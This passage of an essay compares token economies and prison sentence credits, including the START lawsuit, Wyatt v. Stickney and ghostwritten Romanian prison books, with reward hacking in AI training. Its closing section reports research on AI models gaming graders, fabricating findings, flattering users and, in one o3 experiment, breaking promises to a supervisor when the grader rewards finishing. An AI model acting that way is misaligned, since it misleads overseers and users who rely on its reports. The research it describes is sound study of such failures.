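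The men and the Bureau disagreed about whether the staff had provided even the minimum. Four men said they had not received their full two hours of exercise a week. One of them said he had gone without the promised showers and clean clothes for a time. Several said they had lacked some or all of the basic items, including a toothbrush, pencil and paper. The Bureau denied all of this, and the court never decided who was right.

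The government argued that it had to take privileges away to have something to offer as a reward, and that any privilege the men complained of losing must be an incentive. The argument is sound as psychology, and Ayllon and Azrin had chosen their rewards in much the same way. But Wexler called it a legal Catch 22, because a prisoner would be entitled only to the rights he did not mind losing.

Lawyers for both sides recommended three expert witnesses, including Azrin himself. The experts inspected the unit in November 1973. One wrote a generally favourable report and another a generally unfavourable one. The third approved of the design but insisted that such programmes should be voluntary. The judge did not reveal who wrote which report.

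### Why the Bureau closed the programme

In February 1974, while the lawyers were still filing their arguments, Carlson informed the court that START would end by 1 March. He said too few men met its strict criteria and that it used too many staff. The auditors' figures support him on cost, showing that START spent about $46 per man per day, compared with $21 for the medical centre as a whole.

The shortage of men is harder to accept as a full explanation of the closure. By that month the penitentiary at Marion, Illinois, had put 134 men through a "control unit" for long-term segregation. The auditors found no clear difference between its written entry criteria and START's. The official who had chosen the men for START agreed, though he said he had also looked for signs of abnormal behaviour, such as a suicide attempt. Wexler noted that the Bureau also mentioned "widespread misunderstanding"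 of the programme when it gave economic reasons for closing it.

The lawsuit probably contributed to the Bureau's decision to close the unit, which was also half-empty and expensive. Even winning in court would have cost more money and brought more bad publicity. The Bureau returned the remaining men to the prisons they had come from.

### A ruling about hearings

Judge John Oliver ruled on 31 July 1974, five months after START had closed. The Bureau wanted him to dismiss the case and the prisoners wanted him to settle every question in it, but he settled only one. A month earlier, in Wolff v. McDonnell, the Supreme Court had held that prisoners facing serious disciplinary punishment must have a hearing. Oliver decided that a prisoner must have the same sort of hearing before being transferred to START or a programme like it, even if the Bureau called the programme treatment, because the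 transfer changed his conditions so much.

Because the programme no longer existed, he dismissed the other questions, including whether a man could withdraw without penalty and whether START was cruel and unusual punishment. The ruling therefore left token economies lawful in prisons. A warden who held a proper hearing could still have sent a man to a very similar programme, and Carlson had told Congress that the Bureau would keep using rewards.

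Oliver credited the Bureau with good faith and complained of "uninformed and inaccurate publicity". He had received more letters about START than about all his other cases in twelve years. Most of the writers did not believe Carlson's statement that the Bureau never used psychosurgery or electroshock to change behaviour. Public allies can add to the pressure on staff even when a complaint is untrue.

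The lawsuit was countercontrol in Skinner's sense but not gaming, because the men challenged the rules openly, like the Patton patients who objected to paying for meals. The men wanted to leave without climbing the levels, and eventually they did.

### Rewards that became rights

Rulings about hospitals threatened token economies more directly. In Wyatt v. Stickney (1972), a case about Alabama's institutions, Judge Frank Johnson held that committed patients had a constitutional right to treatment in humane surroundings, and he listed what that required. Token wards had been selling patients much of what was on his list. The table compares the list with the rewards Wexler describes at the Anna and Patton hospitals.

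| Sold for tokens | Owed to every patient under Wyatt |
|---|---|
| Key to a locked cabinet (Anna) | A closet or locker |
| Portable screen (Anna) | Screens or curtains for privacy |
| Personal chair (Anna) | A chair |
| Religious services (Anna) | The right to attend them |
| Television (Anna) | A set in the day room |
| Supervised walks (Anna) | Regular and frequent time outdoors |
| Meals (Patton) | An adequate diet |
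| Permission to go to bed (Patton) | A comfortable bed |

The ruling entitled patients to basics such as a locker and a privacy screen, so hospitals could no longer offer them as rewards for work. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1974. Wexler believed that the Alabama institutions had no token economy when the suit began. If he was right, the ruling took away token wards' best rewards even though nobody in the case had complained about tokens.

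The courts also made the usual target behaviours more expensive. Wyatt banned hospitals from forcing patients to do work that maintained the hospital, and allowed voluntary work only at the minimum wage. In Souder v. Brennan (1973), a federal court in Washington ordered the Department of Labor to enforce the minimum wage for patients who worked in non-federal hospitals and institutions across the country. At $1.60 an hour, the usual federal rate at the time, 40 patients working three hours a day would have cost a hospital about $70,000 a year.

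Hospitals that could not afford to pay working patients had to stop using their labor. Patients who were paid could buy cigarettes with cash instead of earning tokens for them, as the men at Draper could at the prison store. In 1976 the Supreme Court limited Souder's effect by ruling in another case that Congress could not impose the minimum wage on most state employers.

Wexler took seriously the worry that these changes would hurt patients. He described a severely depressed and very overweight woman at the Nevada State Hospital who dreaded undressing in front of five others in a bare dormitory. She and her therapist agreed that she would earn tokens for losing weight and spend them only on renting a private room. She lost the weight permanently, recovered from her depression and left the hospital. Under Wyatt, she would have had a curtain or screen from the start, which might have given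 her less reason to lose weight.

But he doubted that designers needed such basic rewards for everyone. Few had looked for others, because they had never had to. Some chronic patients would work to feed kittens, or to get soft-boiled eggs instead of hard-boiled ones. Patients had no constitutional right to either. The psychologist George Fairweather had returned chronic patients to the community at least as successfully using only money and passes as rewards. Fairweather's patients got their food, beds and recreation free, although he sometimes promoted or demoted a whole group together.

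One therapist had been selling meals for tokens, but the new rule required him to feed everybody. He blended all the courses together, served the mush free, and kept charging tokens for recognisable food. The free meal met the nutritional standard but defeated its purpose. The therapist would surely have called it cheating if a patient had done the equivalent with a target behaviour.

### The behaviour analysts' reply

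Behaviour analysts disagreed about how much they had lost in the courts. Ayllon, who had sold the lockers and screens at Anna, accepted the new rights as a minimum and wanted to offer rewards beyond them. He suggested that if every patient had a room and a bed, tokens could buy a choice of room and bed. He condemned START for making men earn back what had been theirs when they entered prison, and said that such deprivation was not standard practice in behaviour modification. He also wanted patients to be free to leave a programme at any time without penalty.

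That would have ruled out START and perhaps much of the Anna programme too. And as Wexler had pointed out, a reward may not motivate a patient for long if she can turn it into a right by withdrawing her consent. Ayllon's answer works only if the extras are attractive enough to earn when the basics are free. Draper, where Milan and colleagues kept meals, visits and medical care outside the points system, suggests that extras can be attractive enough for some tasks.

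Israel Goldiamond, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, worried more about regulation. In *Singling Out Behavior Modification for Legal Regulation*, he answered Paul Friedman, a lawyer who had proposed special review committees for behavioural treatment. Goldiamond accepted that people had committed outrages in the name of behaviour modification but thought abuse by properly trained analysts was rare. He observed that psychiatric hospitals everywhere gave patients more privileges as they improved, yet nobody proposed review committees for that practice.

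Goldiamond's main example was a girl who banged her head so persistently that an institution put her in a football helmet and tied her hands. After rewards failed, therapists slapped her cheek and said "don't" each time she banged her head. She stopped after fewer than a dozen slaps and began to mix with other people. When her parents learned of the slaps, they took her out of the programme, and she went back to the helmet and restraints. Friedman's rules would have required advance approval for the slaps but not for the restraints. Goldiamond argued that busy institutions would choose whatever needed less paperwork.

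Goldiamond did not defend every reward scheme. Experimenters often starve a pigeon to 70% of its normal weight so that it will work for food. He wrote that when an institution similarly creates a need and then makes people earn relief from it, the coercion is severe. He thought a person chooses freely only when there is another well-defined way to get the same thing. Few prisoners have one, which makes their consent hard to judge. A lawyer's account published by the U.S. Senate describes a Michigan case brought on behalf of men who "supposedly had volunteered" for such a programme.

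### A useful tool, or abuse that designers had not stopped

People who think recipients' allies destroyed a useful tool can cite the control unit at Marion, which outlasted START. It had no levels and few privileges to earn, although the Bureau's own policy called for both. Some of its inmates told the auditors they did not know what staff expected of them or how long they would stay. Officials had first named the unit CARE but dropped the name because they felt such acronyms attracted bad publicity. A programme with published rules and a memorable name was easier to sue, as Goldiamond had feared. A reformatory at El Reno, Oklahoma, ran a control unit with levels and tokens, and none of the eight men who had completed it by August 1974 had needed to return. The Bureau gave up that unit too when it decided to concentrate such prisoners at Marion.

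This argument assumes that START worked, and the evidence for that is thin. Six of its ten graduates later adjusted acceptably, according to a paper by its former manager, while the other four were back in long-term segregation. GAO criticised the Bureau for setting no definite goals and using no comparison group. Of the first 90 men to leave ordinary lock-up in the Marion unit, staff considered 40 ready to rejoin other prisoners. Many had been sent there for joining a work stoppage, so they may have been easier cases. Still, START graduated 10 of 23 prisoners, which is not clearly a better result.

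The opposing argument is that outsiders exposed coercion that designers had tolerated or written into the rules. At START, officials saw no need for a hearing until prisoners sued, and staff kept men behind covered windows for weeks. The abuse was far worse at the Sunland Training Center in Miami, an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. In 1972 a committee of inquiry found that staff in a behaviour modification programme, which included a token economy, had beaten residents with paddles and kept them in restraints and seclusion. They had also forced some residents to perform sexual acts in front of others as punishment. The psychologist who had set up the programme was on the premises.

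Sunland is hard to reconcile with the view that recipients' power is the main danger to a token economy. Its residents had very little power, and the scheme still deteriorated into cruelty. It is also a problem for Goldiamond. He could reply that a properly trained analyst would never have allowed such punishments, but then any analyst who allowed them would count as improperly trained, whatever training they had received. Behaviour analysts served on the committee and later helped Florida write rules for such programmes, which suggests that they did not expect training alone to prevent a repetition.

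Designers could also bargain. Geller and colleagues, who ran a token programme in Virginia's prisons, describe adapting it in a 1977 account subtitled *Issues, Problems, and Compromises*. At Springfield, by contrast, the Bureau closed the unit before anyone had worked out what a lawful version would look like. The Virginia designers' willingness to compromise is poor evidence that prisoners had grown stronger, because a compromise can come from a warden's convenience as easily as from a prisoner's rights. Either kind can weaken the link between behaviour and reward.

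A judge also ordered the release of 32 men from Marion's control unit, ruling that 16 months there was too harsh a punishment for a work stoppage. The Bureau released the men but kept the unit because, unlike START, it met a need for somewhere to put men the Bureau considered dangerous.

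## Whether rich and well-connected prisoners game sentence credits more

The men who sued over START relied on free lawyers, but a rich prisoner can hire his own help. Romania, China and the United States all grant sentence credits, which take days off a prison term in return for approved behaviour or work. Rich prisoners in all three countries have reportedly hired people who sell time off a sentence.

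### A token that buys only freedom

In most respects a sentence credit works like a token. The prison names an activity, somebody certifies that the prisoner did it, and he exchanges the credit for something he wants. Other prisoners can't steal his credits or win them at cards, because the prison records them in his file, much as the staff at Draper recorded points in cheque accounts. He can get credits he hasn't earned only by falsifying the record or influencing the people who keep it.

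Cash from home gave men at Draper less reason to earn points, but rich prisoners want sentence credits as much as anyone else does because they can't buy early release. They can also pay someone else to do the work if it can be done out of sight, such as writing a manuscript that a visitor then brings in. This would be difficult with a task like making their beds.

Mistakes with sentence credits are also harder to correct. The staff at Draper could fine a cheat the next morning, but a prison that shortens a man's sentence for work he didn't do may not find out until he has gone home.

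### Romanian prisoners and their books

Romanian law gave a prisoner 30 days off his sentence for each scientific paper he published or invention he patented, according to Radio Romania International's *“Writers” in prison* (2016). The idea dated from the communist era. Fox 26 Houston's *Romania probes hundreds of books written by prisoners* explains that it was meant for intellectuals unsuited to manual labour, because skilled manual workers could already shorten their terms by working.

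For years hardly anyone used it. The justice ministry's figures appear in Retraction Watch's *Romanian law shortens jail time for prisoners who write books* (2016):

| Year | Works published by prisoners |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2010 | 1 a year |
| 2011 | 3 |
| 2012 | 6 |
| 2013 | 11 |
| 2014 | 60 |
| 2015 | 331 |

Other counts differ a little, but all show the same jump. Romania Insider's *How many books published by prison authors in Romania?* (2016) describes a list released by the prison administration, with 188 authors and more than 400 titles from 2013 to 2015. The authors included former ministers, a mayor, media owners and a group of football executives and agents convicted over player transfers. Dan Voiculescu, one of the country's richest men, had published ten books since entering prison in August 2014, enough for 300 days off his sentence. Dinel Staicu, a businessman convicted of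 fraud, had also written ten, seven of them on fiscal matters.

Officially, a university professor recommended each book, a publisher printed it, a prison committee reviewed it, and a judge decided whether it counted. Staicu's publisher told Retraction Watch that judges had often refused to accept books. But these checks depended on people actually reading the books. If four people independently read a book and each has an even chance of spotting a fake, about one fake in 16 gets through. If only the professor reads it and the others trust him, half get through, and if nobody reads it, all of them do.

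Prosecutors suspected that last possibility. Stiripesurse.ro's *Anticorruption prosecutors open case on 'scientific' works of convicts* reports that Romania's National Anticorruption Directorate opened a case in January 2016. The prosecutors believed that professors, publishers and members of prison committees had worked together to pass prisoners off as authors. Several professors had allegedly vouched for works after seeing only the title, and some had used the same wording for several books. These were suspicions, not verdicts. In December 2015 prisoners at Rahova, a prison in Bucharest, had 46 works in progress. According to iNFOnews' *Romania*, one 212-page book had apparently taken seven hours to write, or about two minutes a page, which is hard to believe.

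### A former prime minister's 105 days

One court ruling shows that books could make a prisoner eligible for release sooner, though little examination of them was required. In July 2014 a Bucharest court considered whether to release Adrian Năstase, a former prime minister serving four and a half years for corruption. Because he was over 60, he could apply after a third of his sentence, or 547 days. The ruling, Judecătoria Sector 4 Bucureşti's *Sentinţa penală nr. 2598* (2014), records that a prison committee had credited him with 556 days by 3 July: 179 served on the current term, 272 from an earlier period of custody, and 105 for three scholarly works, two of which he had published in May and June of that year. Without the 105 days, he could not yet have applied.

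The works allowed him to apply 105 days earlier. Without them, he would have had 471 days by the hearing on 23 July, 76 fewer than he needed.

The anticorruption prosecutor opposed Năstase's release. Among other things, she said the file contained too little about the scientific value of the last two works, even though his lawyers had submitted professors' appraisals. He replied that the prison needed the works only to count his days, so it had no reason to review them. The judge accepted the 105 days without discussing the works' quality, noted his good conduct, and ordered his conditional release.

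None of this shows that Năstase cheated. The prosecutor didn't accuse him of using a ghostwriter, and his lawyers described him as a lifelong author. But a court that never considers the quality of a prisoner's book cannot tell whether he is a scholar or hired one to write it.

### How one book was caught

George Copos, a businessman, served 423 days of a four-year sentence. When judges released him in April 2015, they credited him with 52 days for work in prison and 150 for five books, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's prison literature* (2016). One of the books was about the marriage alliances of medieval Romanian princes.

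A historian, Cătălin Parfene, recognised Copos's book as his own master's thesis from 2005. He found out by luck, since Copos had apparently bought every copy except the one that the publisher had to send to the national library, according to a Guardian report reprinted by the Taipei Times (2016). Parfene's former thesis adviser had written the preface. The University of Bucharest's ethics committee later called the book "subtle plagiarism" and found clear signs that Copos could not have written it. By then Copos was free, and the Guardian thought it unlikely that he would go back to prison for the missing 30 days. Prosecutors questioned him in August 2016.

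Prisoners seem to have made a habit of buying up their own print runs. Balkanist's *Romanian Prison Poetry* reports that another convicted businessman, whose books had a print run of 200, took 160 of the copies himself. A prisoner who has paid for a text he didn't write has good reason to avoid readers, since any of them might recognise it. The library copy made it possible to check the text, though nobody had planned it for that purpose.

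### Why the surge came when it did

The Romanian case is probably the best evidence for the claim that a scheme decays as its recipients gain power. The rule had been loose for years without much abuse. Then the anticorruption drive sent many people with money, education and friends in universities to prison. Ovidiu Vanghele, a Romanian journalist, made this link in NPR Illinois' *Romania Investigates Hundreds Of Publications Written By Prisoners* (2016) and said that only "VIP inmates" really used the rule. Careless design made the abuse possible, but it doesn't explain why the abuse began so late.

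Parliament also rewrote the law in 2013, which makes the timing harder to interpret. The courts are unlikely to have jailed five times as many rich people in 2015 as in 2014, so much of the last jump probably came from prisoners learning the trick from one another. Gheorghe Popescu, a famous footballer who wrote four books in prison, had shared a cell with Copos.

These men also sought help from outside the prison, whereas the prisoners in the earlier model of leverage tried to influence the officers they dealt with directly. The professors who signed recommendations didn't work for the prison, and nobody audited them. They faced almost no risk of a penalty, so even a small fee or an old friendship could be enough to persuade them to sign.

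The justice minister wanted to scrap the rule, but the magistrates' council overruled her. The government suspended it until September 2016, then settled for stricter terms, described in IntelliNews' *Romania takes tough stance on prison books*. A prisoner could now save at most 20 days, however many books he wrote. The national research council would assess each work without knowing who wrote it, and the prison would monitor the writing. The cap is the most important change, since prisoners had previously earned 30 days for every book, or 300 days for ten. Hiding the author's name also makes it harder for a famous prisoner to benefit from his reputation, though an assessor may be able to guess the author from the subject, as with a history of Steaua Bucharest football club.

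### Patents for sale in China

In China, a court must reduce a prisoner's sentence if he has produced an invention or an important technical innovation, according to *How Innovations are Created to Cut Prison Terms*, a page from the country's patent office, CNIPA.

The best-documented beneficiary is Nan Yong, a former vice-chairman of the Chinese Football Association. He was sentenced to ten and a half years in prison in June 2012, during a crackdown on corruption and match-fixing. In December 2014 a Beijing court cut his sentence by a year. China IPR's *prison inventions and patent subsidies* (2015) lists his four patents as a football training device, a portable goal, a stand for mobile devices and a computer monitor. China Daily (2014) found all four in the patent office's database and reported that he had also published a novel.

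A few weeks later the Beijing Youth Daily reported that agencies were selling patents to prisoners. China Economic Review's *Sentence reduction law spurs underground market in prisoner patents* lists the prices reporters heard, from 6,800 yuan (about $1,100) to nearly $10,000 per patent. If four patents took a year off a sentence, as they did for Nan, a prisoner would pay about $12 for each day of freedom at the lowest price and about $110 at the highest. Many families who are far from rich could afford the lower price.

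Nan had a technical subject he knew well. The prices show that sellers expected customers, but they don't show that he or anyone else bought a patent. A prison official in Tianjin told the newspaper that he had never come across the practice, though he would also say that if he had been fooled.

A patent is evidence that an invention is new, but the patent office has no particular reason to check whether the man named on the form thought of it. The prison and the court have to check that. The prison applies for the sentence reduction and the court decides, a Tianjin court official told China Daily (2015). But the prison may also have helped the inmate make the claim it should be checking. A Beijing prison worker told the same paper that much depended on the prison, because a well-equipped one would help an inmate make his invention and put him in touch with a patent agency.

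China had a rule against bought inventions before the newspaper's report. A provision translated in China IPR's *jail house inventors and fake jail infringements* (2014) required the authorities to check that a prisoner had achieved his result independently while serving his sentence. Nan received his reduction six months after that translation appeared, so the authorities either checked and believed him or did not check very rigorously.

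Prisoners without money or office have used the rule too. While in a Hubei prison, Wu Mingrong, a thief who used to open locks with toothpicks, invented a lock that he couldn't open himself. He patented it and got time off his 20-year sentence, according to DNA India's *Chinese lock picker invents anti-theft device in prison*. It seems unlikely that he bought the idea.

### Learning to look addicted

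In the United States, prisoners could buy a false history of addiction. The federal Residential Drug Abuse Program consists of 500 hours of treatment, and prisoners who complete it can leave up to 12 months early. To enter, they must show that they have a verifiable drug or alcohol disorder. Collins reported for the Associated Press that convicts had for years passed on the tip to claim one.

RDAP Law Consultants, a Michigan firm, contacted defendants and prisoners and offered, for a fee, to help them qualify for the federal Residential Drug Abuse Program, according to the Justice Department. Its managing partner, Tony Pham, coached people he knew had no substance use disorder to fake or exaggerate one. The firm told clients to arrive at prison drunk or pretend to be in withdrawal, according to Prison Legal News' *Con Who Conned Cons is Sentenced to Federal Prison*. It took at least $2,628,137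 in fees between September 2012 and January 2019. Pham was living in a halfway house when the scheme began.

Police arrested Pham and two other managing partners, Samuel Copenhaver and Constance Moerland, in January 2019, and all three later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Pham got six years in prison, according to the IRS's *Prison consultant sentenced to six years*.

This differs from the Romanian case because a client who lied to get in faked only the condition for entry and still had to sit through the treatment to earn the reward. The English hospital that paid pregnant women to stop smoking had checked for the same trick and found none, but it was offering shopping vouchers rather than a year off a prison sentence. The American clients who lied also took places from others. Ankney's *Scammers Deprive Prisoners with Legitimate Substance Abuse Problems of BOP Drug Treatment* reports that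 about 15,600 people took part in 2018 and that thousands more were waiting.

If the firm charged an average of $5,000, its fees would have come from about 525 clients over more than six years. The programme treated some 15,600 people in one of those years alone, so these clients would have been well under 1% of participants, and not all of them were lying. However, other consultants may have done the same. Prisoners can also follow the old tip without paying anyone, so a poor prisoner who lies convincingly about his drinking leaves no invoice for prosecutors to find.

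### Credits that prisons failed to give

The newest American evidence points in the opposite direction. The First Step Act of 2018 lets federal prisoners earn credits for classes and work, which move them sooner to a halfway house, home confinement or release. The Government Accountability Office, which had examined START under its earlier name, looked at 29,934 people who had earned enough credits to move between March and December 2024. The Bureau of Prisons had not applied all the earned credits for 21,190 of them (71%). BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026) quotes the finding and estimates the cost to taxpayers at about $93 million a year, but the range of $8 million to $313 million is so wide that the middle figure means little.

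Colorado's prison system has also taken credits back. Wilson (2026), in *Colorado gave some prisoners earned time off their sentences*, describes how the discovery of a clerical error and confusion over parole eligibility added years to some prisoners' time in prison.

Neither case involves gaming, and both fit the organisational view. They also suggest that wealth could help prisoners correct mistakes, since a prisoner with a good lawyer is more likely to notice that 60 days are missing and to get them back. If so, money can help a rich prisoner correct his record as well as falsify it. The auditors' overall figure doesn't show whether the other 29% were better connected.

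### A higher rate or only a different form

Exposed cases are a poor guide to who cheats, because journalists and prosecutors look hardest at famous people. Suppose a prison system has 200 prominent prisoners and 20,000 others, and one in ten of each group cheats. If investigators examine half of the prominent prisoners and one in 200 of the others, they will catch about ten cheats in each group. A newspaper reader would conclude that half the cheats were prominent, when only about one in a hundred were.

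The Chinese reports are especially open to this problem. Gizmodo points out that a Communist Party youth group publishes the Beijing Youth Daily, and that the paper's article concentrated on corrupt former officials, including a health official who had filed 11 patents since his imprisonment. An ordinary burglar who bought a patent would have been less newsworthy.

Romania's figures are better because the prison administration listed everyone who had published, famous or not. Scrutiny may explain which names the newspapers printed, but it doesn't explain the total of 331 books in a year. Most prisoners couldn't have used this route, since they had to pay to print their own work. Wealth therefore probably increased the amount of gaming there and did not just change its form. The size of the increase is uncertain because nobody has sorted the 400 or so titles into real and fake.

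Whether rich prisoners cheat more overall is harder to determine. A poor prisoner might get a workshop foreman to credit him with days he spent in his cell, which would leave no text in which a historian could recognise his own thesis. To compare rich and poor prisoners fairly, an auditor would have to draw credits at random from both groups' files and check each one just as thoroughly. The American case gives some reason to expect a smaller difference than the headlines suggest, because prisoners there could lie without paying anyone, and the firm sold only coaching.

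## Whether the lesson carries over to training AI systems

Romanian prisoners could get 30 days off a sentence for a book that perhaps nobody had read. Developers of AI systems run a similar risk when they reward work because it has passed a check. They train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The grader may be automatic tests, another model or a person, and its score is the reward. The counterpart of gaming is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its developers did not intend.

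In this comparison the model is the recipient, the grader is the officer and the developer is the designer. Nothing corresponds to the ward shop, where patients bought cigarettes with their tokens, because a reward in training is a number that the software uses to adjust the model. A model cannot hoard rewards, sell them or lose them to a thief, so most of what patients did with tokens between earning and spending them has no parallel. The nearest thing to forgery would be tampering with the software that records the score. False scores and influence over the scorer have much closer parallels in AI training.

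### Comparisons that researchers make themselves

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the paper that cited the review of 96 token-economy studies, directly connects reinforcement learning with behaviour analysis. Other researchers borrow from economics or biology. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) treats the reward for each feature of an answer as a price and the model as a supplier. To find the price of formatting, for example, one deletes only the formatting from many answers and measures how far the average score drops.

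The purpose is to forecast how a model will respond to new rewards before training it on them. The designers at Draper had to change the reward for watching the news and see who came. They would recognize two complications in the forecast. Raising the reward for formatting may also produce longer answers, because long answers tend to contain more formatting. And one more formatted element adds little to an answer that already has a dozen, just as a second locked cabinet is worth little to a patient who has one.

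These comparisons are with markets in general. Applying findings about language models to wards and prisons is an analogy, and each step of it has to be checked.

### Rewards for work not done

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that AI systems now routinely take unintended routes to a good score, such as writing a program that produces the answers to particular tests without solving the general problem, or playing down faults in their work. A prisoner with a ghostwritten book did much the same, because the certificate depended on something easier to produce than scholarship.

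One experiment closely resembles the design repairs at Draper. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, to question other models and discover hidden bad behaviour. They first tried scoring each investigation separately, either by how worrying its findings looked or by a pass or fail on a model with a planted fault. This gave the auditor the same incentive as an officer who earns a bonus for every bed he fails, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

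Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and devoted half of the training to avoiding false accusations. The auditor scored 72.7 for quality, against 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, and 99.6 for not accusing innocent models. This supports the view that gaming is a design fault, because Rosu and Wang reduced it by changing the reward rule while keeping the same kind of learner.

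A false score can do more damage in training than on a ward, because what the model learns from it may spread to other behaviour. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic found that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend could make it misbehave in other ways. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite that study among evidence that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, connect it with sabotage of research.

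Developers can partly prevent the spread by telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, which narrows the gap between what they ask for and what they reward. At Draper this would have meant announcing that the men could leave the cellblock without punching the clock, which would have ended the deception but not the absences. A model trained this way may also keep taking the shortcut, and Højmark and colleagues note that the method can leave unwanted behaviour behind.

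### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the adjustments together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please. It also thought that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to relying too much on "short-term feedback".

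Here the users did the scoring, and the AI's answers influenced them much as a pleasant patient influences an aide. In the earlier model of leverage, the risk of a penalty kept the officer honest. Nobody penalises a user for approving a bad answer, so even a small pleasure in being agreed with can bias the score. But the AI could not threaten the users, and it need not have had any plan, because answers that people liked became more common whatever produced them.

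OpenAI's part in the failure is easier to document than the users' part. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

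OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not report how much more sycophantic the model had become, or how much of the increase came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To measure the effect of the ratings, it would have had to train the same model twice, once with them and once without.

### How an unrewarded habit spreads

A model can also become more sycophantic when the grader cares only about correct answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with an equation from evolutionary biology. They give each answer a trait score s, which might be 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by:

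ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when training tends to make answers with the trait more likely. The full version, the Price equation, has a second term for changes in the trait scores themselves. That term is zero here because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. A training step makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely. Agreeing answers become 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04 times as likely on average, so agreement rises from 50% to 52%, even though the grader rewarded only correctness. Similarly, an aide who gives a patient tokens for making the bed may also reinforce the compliments the patient usually offers at the same time.

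Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. In some runs, each prompt passed on another person's suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. Other runs had no suggestions. The researchers rewarded only correct answers. Training lasted 100 steps of 16 questions each, with eight answers to every question, and they ran each condition three times.

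To measure sycophancy, they asked 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time. If the model chose a wrong option more often when it was suggested, the suggestion was influencing the model. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes, but it can't forecast them, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after each step as well as before it. The result matters for the comparison with countercontrol because sycophancy can grow without any influence on the grader, so a model's flattery is weak evidence that somebody has rewarded flattery.

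### Testing whose approval a model follows

A model that writes honest reports while honesty earns rewards may be doing what its developers want or what its grader wants. The two produce the same reports. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that guides what the model does. They separated the two possibilities by changing those beliefs:

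1. They invented a world in which two authorities wanted opposite things. In one version, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of computer code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another.
2. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents described what the authorities wanted and never how a model behaved, so that there was no behaviour to copy.
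3. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each used a particular style. If the style followed the grader's preference when the preferences were swapped, the model was siding with the grader.

In earlier trials, the documents described only one authority, and models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. Setting two authorities against each other solved this problem. The researchers also checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that the model trained to please users preferred users to the grader.

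They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run. The run focused on capabilities and left out safety training, so these were not the versions the public used. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. This increase was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others. Choices among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

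A further experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

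The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Training had made the model's honesty depend more on the grader, as bed-making at Draper depended on the points. It had not simply made the model dishonest, since the late version was more honest than the early one when, according to the documents, honesty was rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained until they cheated on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one in one model family, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents had not mentioned the models' particular tricks, which suggests that the cheating models had learned something broader than those tricks.

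The evidence that reward-seeking increased during training comes from one run and mostly short tasks. The researchers checked whether later versions of o3 had merely absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not account for the change. But they had to adjust the procedure extensively before it worked, which makes a negative result on another model hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports such a result from trying the method on Olmo 3, whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked as well on it.

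### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework breaks a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures behind it, so that researchers can measure those pressures and compare explanations. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

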